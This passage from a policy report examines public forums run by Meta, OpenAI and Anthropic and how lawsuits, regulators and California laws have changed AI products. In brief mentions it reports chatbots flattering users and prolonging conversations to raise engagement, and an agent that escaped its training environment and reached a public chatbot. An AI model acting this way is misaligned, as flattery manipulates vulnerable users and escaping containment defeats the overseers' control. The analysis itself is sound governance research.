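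| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |

Some of these shifts came from undecided people making up their minds. In the US, support for memory that users can delete rose by 11 points, but opposition fell by only three, and the share answering "don't know" fell by eight.

The wording probably mattered too. The proposals on memory said that chatbots would use past conversations "to offer the best user experience". People might have answered differently if the stated purpose had been to keep users talking or to sell advertising. Comparison with the control group can't reveal this kind of bias, because that group read the same words.

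### What Meta did with the answers

Meta chose the four countries and, according to its description of the forums, prefers topics that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". Broad questions stay relevant longer, but they make it hard to trace a particular launch decision back to a forum. None of the 12 questions in the 2023 report asked how Meta should test its chatbots or who should be able to stop a release.

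When the results came out, Meta (2024) said only that its teams were reviewing them to help plan future work. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, credits the forum with guiding notifications about the use of AI, informing the company's approach to chatbot memory, and helping a team choose a more neutral default manner for AI agents. All of this fits the survey results. But Meta had its own reasons to want chatbots that remember their users, and outsiders would need to see its plans from before the forum to know whether the forum changed them.

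Meta says an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual reality, played a direct role in the launch of "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public spaces in its Horizon virtual worlds.

Romance is a harder test of the forum's influence. More than 70% of participants in every country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship, but the leaked Meta rules that Reuters reported on nearly two years later allowed romantic conversations even with children. Meta changed those rules in response to questions from Reuters, after the large majority at its own forum had not led it to do so. Its account of the forum says that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy, but doesn't mention the finding on romance.

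### The later forums

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford brought together 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss AI agents. As in 2023, each country held a separate deliberation, and 1,033 people formed a control group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users are told and stay in control. They also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

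Critics had evidently asked how Meta used such findings. Stanford's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* said that Meta would disclose more about this, and that the lab would call participants from every forum since 2022 to report back. Yet Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, names no product change. It presents the results as support for personalised AI, which Meta was already building.

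Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in an industry-wide forum on AI agents in November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. Academics and nonprofits vetted the briefing materials, and 503 people from the US and India deliberated. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of agents doing medical and financial tasks. They became more open to those tasks if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

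Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* doesn't identify any product change that resulted from the forum. A product that matched the participants' wishes wouldn't prove that the forum had influenced it. For example, ChatGPT Wallet makes users approve each purchase, as participants wanted, but OpenAI had no part in the forum.

Stanford planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. In August, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* (2026) listed only the 2025 forum.

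Meta's forum on AI wearables, also held in November 2025, had 550 participants in India and the US. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported the results for the 319 Americans in June 2026. Support for glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to rose from 73% to 86%, and opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%. These proposals were all worded from the wearer's point of view ("I should control..."), and participants themselves brought up the people being filmed.

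The forum also asked who should decide how people use AI glasses in public, and participants could support more than one answer. By the end, 68% supported leaving the decision to individuals, 39% to governments and 24% to companies. None of these shares had changed by a statistically significant amount, but support for having no rules fell significantly, from 36% to 24%. The exercise left every decision about the design of the glasses with the company, although most participants did not support letting companies decide how people use them.

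### A survey at OpenAI and a public constitution at Anthropic

OpenAI asked people for their views individually, without discussion. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on matters where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time.

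If agreement means preferring the same answer out of two, guessing would score 50%, so 80% is good but not overwhelming. The measure is also indirect because the participants never reviewed the rules themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of the rules.

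Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers, helped by AI models, turned them into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted a clarification allowing political content written for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people. It also put off a decision on erotica for adults, then announced plans to allow it two months later and subsequently shelved them. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure that they would have recognised their own views in them.

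The refusal on political content may well have been right. A message tailored to one voter looks harmless on its own, but a system that writes millions of them could manipulate an election. Participants saw single answers and had no reason to think about scale. A company that had to follow such a survey's results could become less safe, so there is a case for requiring it to explain its refusals instead.

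The reviewers also considered product changes already under way, and OpenAI said it was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control", but the public did not control the questions or the outcome in the 2025 study.

Anthropic had let the public set more of the agenda in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* recounts how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, brought together about 1,000 Americans to draft a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Participants could propose principles and vote on other people's. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

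Anthropic trained a research model on the public constitution and found it less biased than a model trained on the company's own version, and about as capable. It did not adopt the public constitution for Claude, but it used one principle from the exercise, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, in training Claude 3, released in 2024. The change was small, but outsiders can identify it, which they can't do with most of Meta's changes.

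### Expert councils

Companies also set up councils of specialists to advise them. Arnstein would have called most of these councils placation, because members give advice but the company keeps the decision. When OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, it said it remained responsible for its own choices. Some members had already advised on parental controls, including the wording of alerts to parents whose child might be in distress. That advice was easy to accept because it improved a feature OpenAI had decided to build. When the council unanimously opposed the company's plan for adult content, OpenAI continued with the plan at first.

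Advisory board members who have no vote can still resign in public. In June 2022, nine of the 12 members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, said they would resign. The company had announced plans for Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings, although most of the board had advised against even a limited police trial. Axon paused the project. But a board can resign in protest only once, and its members must be free to say why they left.

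None of these companies had to follow the advice it received. By Arnstein's standard, the forums and OpenAI's survey counted as consultation. Anthropic's exercise came closest to partnership, because participants wrote some of the principles, but the company alone decided what to do with them.

### Why companies do so little with the answers

Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023, before any of the exercises on chatbots described here. Most interviewees approved of public participation, but few had much experience of it. When their companies consulted outsiders, they usually chose experts.

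Useful participation was difficult partly because it takes time and trained staff, and because a company has to build relationships with communities before it needs anything from them. One interviewee wanted to do more but thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority. Nobody was clearly responsible for the work, and those who took it on got little recognition. In larger companies, some people had to present concerns about fairness as a way to increase revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this, because the benefits of listening to the public are hard to measure.

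Interviewees also worried that AI was developing too quickly for the public to follow. The forums are slow by comparison. Stanford published its report on the 2023 forum six months after the event and its report on the AI glasses forum after seven months, and OpenAI can release several models in that time. Meta could have seen the results before they were published, however.

Secrecy and the lack of any commercial reward both make consultation harder. Some interviewees feared that publishing their methods would give away intellectual property or create bad publicity. One said that five years of critical headlines about technology companies had not affected share prices or revenue. The same person described a well-funded project in which staff were told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is one person's recollection, but it is unusually direct evidence that a company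 wanted a particular result.

General-purpose models were also difficult to consult the public about, because people struggle to discuss a system that could be used for almost anything. One interviewee recalled a public discussion of AI models that lacked focus and, in the company's view, had no useful impact. Product teams got clearer answers when they asked about something specific, which suggests that Meta's preference for broad topics has a drawback.

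Companies already use A/B tests, which cost less than public forums, to learn what people want. These tests record what users do in the moment, and in April 2025 they favoured the flattering version of ChatGPT. Participants in a forum hear the arguments before saying what they would choose, and they include people who don't use the product. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery might still, on reflection, want the company to reduce it.

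### Publicity or influence

Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed worried about "participation washing", in which a company uses public involvement to make its decisions look legitimate. One feared that public involvement would become a "marketing veneer of responsible AI".

The forums seem to improve people's opinion of the technology. In every country at Meta's 2023 and 2024 forums, and in the US in 2025, more participants thought that AI had a positive impact after deliberating than before. The US share rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025. Stanford's lab also held a symposium in July 2026 on the obstacles people face in adopting AI, which matter a great deal to companies selling it. Rose (2026), a sympathetic writer, also makes a commercial case in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, arguing that public input would ease anxiety about AI and "boost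 adoption".

Defenders can answer that people may like AI more because they understand it better. In the US, the share of participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69% during the 2023 forum, so participants didn't simply become less critical. A company that profits from listening also has a reason to keep doing it. Stanford publishes the results, so a company can't easily hide an unwelcome one. Without the 2023 report, nobody outside Meta could have compared its rules on romance with what the participants wanted.

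A company that wants good publicity may still let the public influence its decisions, so its motive matters less than the outcome. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose and outcomes, as well as the design, of exercises commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The most convincing evidence of influence would be a company giving up revenue because of what the public said. None of the changes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have attributed to these exercises clearly required a company to do that. Notifications, a disability principle and a clearer rule on political writing are worth having, but they cost the companies little.

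### Designs that would give the public more power

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could set the agenda and ask whether companies should build a system at all, a question that no company has put to its own forum. Because the assembly would be independent, somebody would still have to make the companies comply.

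A duty to respond would be easier to introduce, and Meta already accepts one for its social networks. Its Oversight Board, an independent panel, reviews decisions about posts there. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, and must respond publicly to the board's broader recommendations within 60 days. Under the same deadline, Meta would have had to say by mid-2024 whether it accepted the majority view on romance from the 2023 forum.

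A company could also show a small panel of the public the actual product and its test results before release, under a confidentiality agreement, and let the panel delay the launch. Ordinary people could have judged whether ChatGPT's April 2025 update praised users too much, but they would be less able to judge whether a model had been properly tested for its ability to help with biological weapons. Even after the forum on AI glasses, only 13% of the American participants could identify the kinds of data that language models use. Ordinary people could still help decide how much risk is acceptable once experts have estimated it.

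Software might reduce the problems of cost, speed and secrecy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested AI agents that each deliberate on behalf of one person. A company could let such agents discuss information that it wouldn't share with the public. Most of the 746 people in the study would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation.

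The agents also introduced a new kind of unfairness, since those told to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence. If a company ran the deliberation in secret on its own system, outsiders could not check for this unfairness or know whether the company had followed the result.

Unless the law requires them, all of these designs depend on a company agreeing to limit its own power. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed pointed to medical devices, where the US regulator expects companies to involve patients. Another warned that AI companies would look for ways around any such rule. For now, campaigners who want a binding decision have to seek it from courts and regulators.

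## What lawsuits, regulators and laws have changed

A court can force a company to change a product, which advisers and public forums can't do. Most legal action against AI companies is too recent to have produced a judgment, so for now the best test of its effect is whether companies changed anything after being sued or investigated. Even a change made soon afterward may have had another cause, such as bad publicity.

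| Case | Claim | Stage in early December 2026 | Change that followed | Does the timing support cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine family against OpenAI, August 2025 | ChatGPT contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide | Pending | Parental controls and stricter rules for teenagers | Partly |
| Families against Character.AI, from October 2024 | Chatbots harmed teenagers, some of whom died | Several cases settled | No open-ended chats for under-18s | Partly |
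| States against Meta | Facebook and Instagram addicted children and hid the risks | Settled in August 2026 | Time limits and other protections for minors | Yes |
| Florida against OpenAI, June 2026 | Deception, negligence and defective design | Pending | None clearly linked | No |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Misleading claims about safety | Pending | None known | Too early |
| Public Citizen and others against five companies, November 2026 | Unfair business practices | Pending | None clearly linked | No |

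### Families' lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents say that OpenAI designed a defective product, put profit ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It blames his "misuse" of the chatbot and points out that its terms forbid users to ask about self-harm, according to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer answers that Adam used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work. If courts accept the misuse defence, the threat of liability will do little to protect the users most likely to ask a chatbot dangerous questions.

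A San Francisco court is handling the case together with similar ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion covering eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Plaintiffs in some of the suits argue that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering versions of ChatGPT, without adequate safety work. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still waiting for an answer in December 2026.

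In September 2025, within weeks of the Raines' suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and said ChatGPT would no longer discuss suicide with users under 18. Thubron attributes the new restrictions to the lawsuit. The suit probably sped them up, but it also brought heavy publicity, and federal regulators began asking questions the same month. GPT-5, which handled mental health crises better than GPT-4o, came out before the Raines sued. A month after announcing the new restrictions, OpenAI relaxed some of its mental health restrictions, which it was free to do because no court had ordered them.

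A later case may test whether these safeguards work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say he had asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days earlier and nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI designed its parental alerts for parents who had linked their account to their child's, so the case may depend heavily on whether the Habibs had linked theirs.

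Character.AI made a more costly change when it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, which meant giving up a group of keen users. The mother of a 14-year-old boy had sued the company in October 2024, and a federal judge let her case proceed in May 2025. *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes lawsuits that three more families filed against Character.AI and Google in September 2025, over a suicide, a suicide attempt and alleged sexual abuse by a chatbot. Character.AI announced the change about six weeks later. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits were only part of the pressure. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, and no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

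### The settlement with Meta

The clearest product changes came from a case about social media. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported that Meta agreed in August 2026, during the second week of a trial, to pay states up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta denied the allegations. The settlement covers Facebook and Instagram, and none of the changes NPR describes is aimed at Meta's chatbots.

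Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also hide the number of likes on minors' posts and offer minors a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to target them. These rules limit the time that Meta can sell to advertisers. There is little doubt that the case caused them, because a judge approved them. The money is a weaker deterrent, since Meta earned about $16 billion in the previous quarter.

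Under the terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules. This fits the theory of races, in which a company loses less by taking a precaution if its rivals take it too.

The trial also produced evidence that Meta would have had little reason to volunteer. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified that the company was obsessed with increasing user numbers. The states argued that Instagram had publicly promoted a feature reminding teenagers to take a break even though very few used it.

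### Inquiries and subpoenas

Regulators can ask for internal records without first proving that anyone broke the law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

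Its 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are part of a separate investigation into possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Neither company is publicly known to have changed a product because of the subpoenas.

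Political pressure has sometimes worked faster. Meta stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers in August 2025, a week after a US senator announced an investigation, according to Income Magazine's *Meta limitează chatboturile AI pentru adolescenţi*. But the Reuters report on Meta's leaked rules, which prompted the investigation, could also have prompted the change. The evidence from Canada is better because OpenAI's change there closely matched the officials' complaint. They had pressed the company over its failure to tell police about an account it had flagged, which belonged to the suspect in a later mass shooting. OpenAI then agreed to new policies on working with Canadian police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

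### Attempts to stop new models

On 28 September 2026, Florida asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. It also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The last request would cover tactics like the replies the companion apps give when a user says goodbye.

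OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before Florida filed the motion. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that the pause followed an incident in which an agent got out of its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Florida's original lawsuit, filed in June, may have added to the pressure, but the incident is a simpler explanation for the pause. An order granting the motion might also have no force outside Florida. The motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

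Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* Lawsuits over deception may not make products safer, because a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less instead of testing more.

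On 12 November, the nonprofit Public Citizen and three other groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current models, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings about catastrophe.

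The groups first have to show that the companies have harmed them. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. A judge who granted the order would need a way to measure which model was "more capable", and developers outside the case could carry on. Anthropic announced its training delay 18 days after the suit, but it had already told investors in October that it was putting off a new model.

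### California's two laws

California passed two laws in 2025 that apply without proof of a past injury. One, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time.

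SB 243 addresses the worst outcomes more than the commercial incentive to keep people chatting. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to continue, but legislators removed that provision. A chatbot that complies with the law can still flatter users or, when they try to leave, hint that it has more to say.

SB 53 requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, an amount that OpenAI took in about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

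SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Companies are barred from punishing them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 might not have qualified, even if their account is correct, because the law doesn't clearly protect conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Flattery and dependence rarely cause harm on that scale, so the law does little for employees worried about them.

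### The White House Accord

The federal government has mostly asked companies for voluntary commitments. An executive order from June 2026 lets them give the government their most powerful models to test for up to 30 days before release. The first draft allowed 90 days, and technology companies pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The order explicitly rules out using this system to create mandatory licences.

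Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but the Accord creates no new legal duties.

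In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, which creates the same conflict of interest that financial auditors face. The Accord doesn't require a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so an auditor could apply a lenient standard without breaking any rule. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, whereas the auditor in Meta's social media settlement has a right to communicate with the state attorneys general, who can go back to court.

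### Why companies can't freely agree to slow down

AI companies that agreed to slow down together could be breaking the law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had conspired to reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

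According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the subscribers accept that a company may slow down alone, or ask the government for rules or an exemption. They object to companies acting together. To win, they will have to prove that the leaders made an agreement, because endorsing a rival's essay is not enough by itself.

Courts might reject such an agreement even if the companies were sincerely concerned about safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition serves the public, and exceptions are left to Congress. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, so companies could agree on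 how to test a model with less legal risk than on when to release it. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, which may discourage cooperation even if this suit fails.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Sam Altman replied that companies could start safety work without one. Both can be right, since sharing test results carries less legal risk than agreeing to a pause. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would let competitors discuss limits that happened to protect their profits. A legal limit on the speed of AI development would avoid this problem because the government would set it.

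### Liability and compulsory insurance

Lawsuits also influence companies that nobody has sued yet, by making accidents more expensive. California bars AI developers from arguing in their defence that their system caused harm autonomously. But liability has a limit, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

In an invented example, a company has $10 billion and each year runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve the risk. It would save the public an average of $500 million a year but the company only $50 million, so the company doesn't buy it.

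Now suppose the law requires insurance for the full $100 billion. Before adding its own costs, an insurer would charge about $1 billion a year, or $500 million if the company takes the precaution. That gives the company good reason to pay for it. But if the insurer charges the same price either way, the company gains nothing from the precaution and has even less reason to be careful than before, a problem economists call moral hazard.

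*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect companies, set prices for each customer, make customers bear part of the loss and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. But they have sometimes failed to do this, and have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

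Trout proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from one specialist insurer that the leading developers own jointly. A developer couldn't insure itself through its own subsidiary. With a single insurer, no competitor could attract developers with weaker safety requirements, and each developer would have a reason to care about the others' precautions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

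The risk may be too large for the insurance plan to work. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to the Public Citizen complaint that Athrappully describes. If insurers in the invented example would cover only $20 billion, the precaution would save the company $150 million in premiums and expected losses, which is still half of what the precaution costs.

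Trout sees less use for insurance against ordinary product accidents, because customers already punish companies for unsafe products. That assumption is weaker for a chatbot whose users enjoy the flattery that harms them. Lawsuits by users and their families may matter more for such chatbots, because a large AI company can afford to pay damages for individual injuries and so stands to lose money from each one.

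### The case against heavier rules

The Trump administration argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China. In December 2025, the president signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. White House adviser David Sacks complained of "50 states running in 50 different directions", according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. The order also proposes a national law that would leave state child safety laws in place.

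OpenAI made a similar argument about consistency in its response to Florida's motion, saying that governments should set safety standards for the whole industry, not just one company. Nine state courts are now considering similar claims against OpenAI and could issue conflicting orders. A company restricted by one state's court could also lose customers to a rival that is no safer.

These are good arguments for a single national standard, but not for a weak or voluntary one, and the December order didn't create a national standard. The argument about China applies mainly to rules that delay powerful models and has little bearing on whether a chatbot should press a teenager to keep talking.

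Government control over releases could also be misused. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. Jain was most concerned about secrecy in the testing process. Published criteria and a right to appeal to a court would reduce the risk of political interference, whether the review was voluntary or compulsory.
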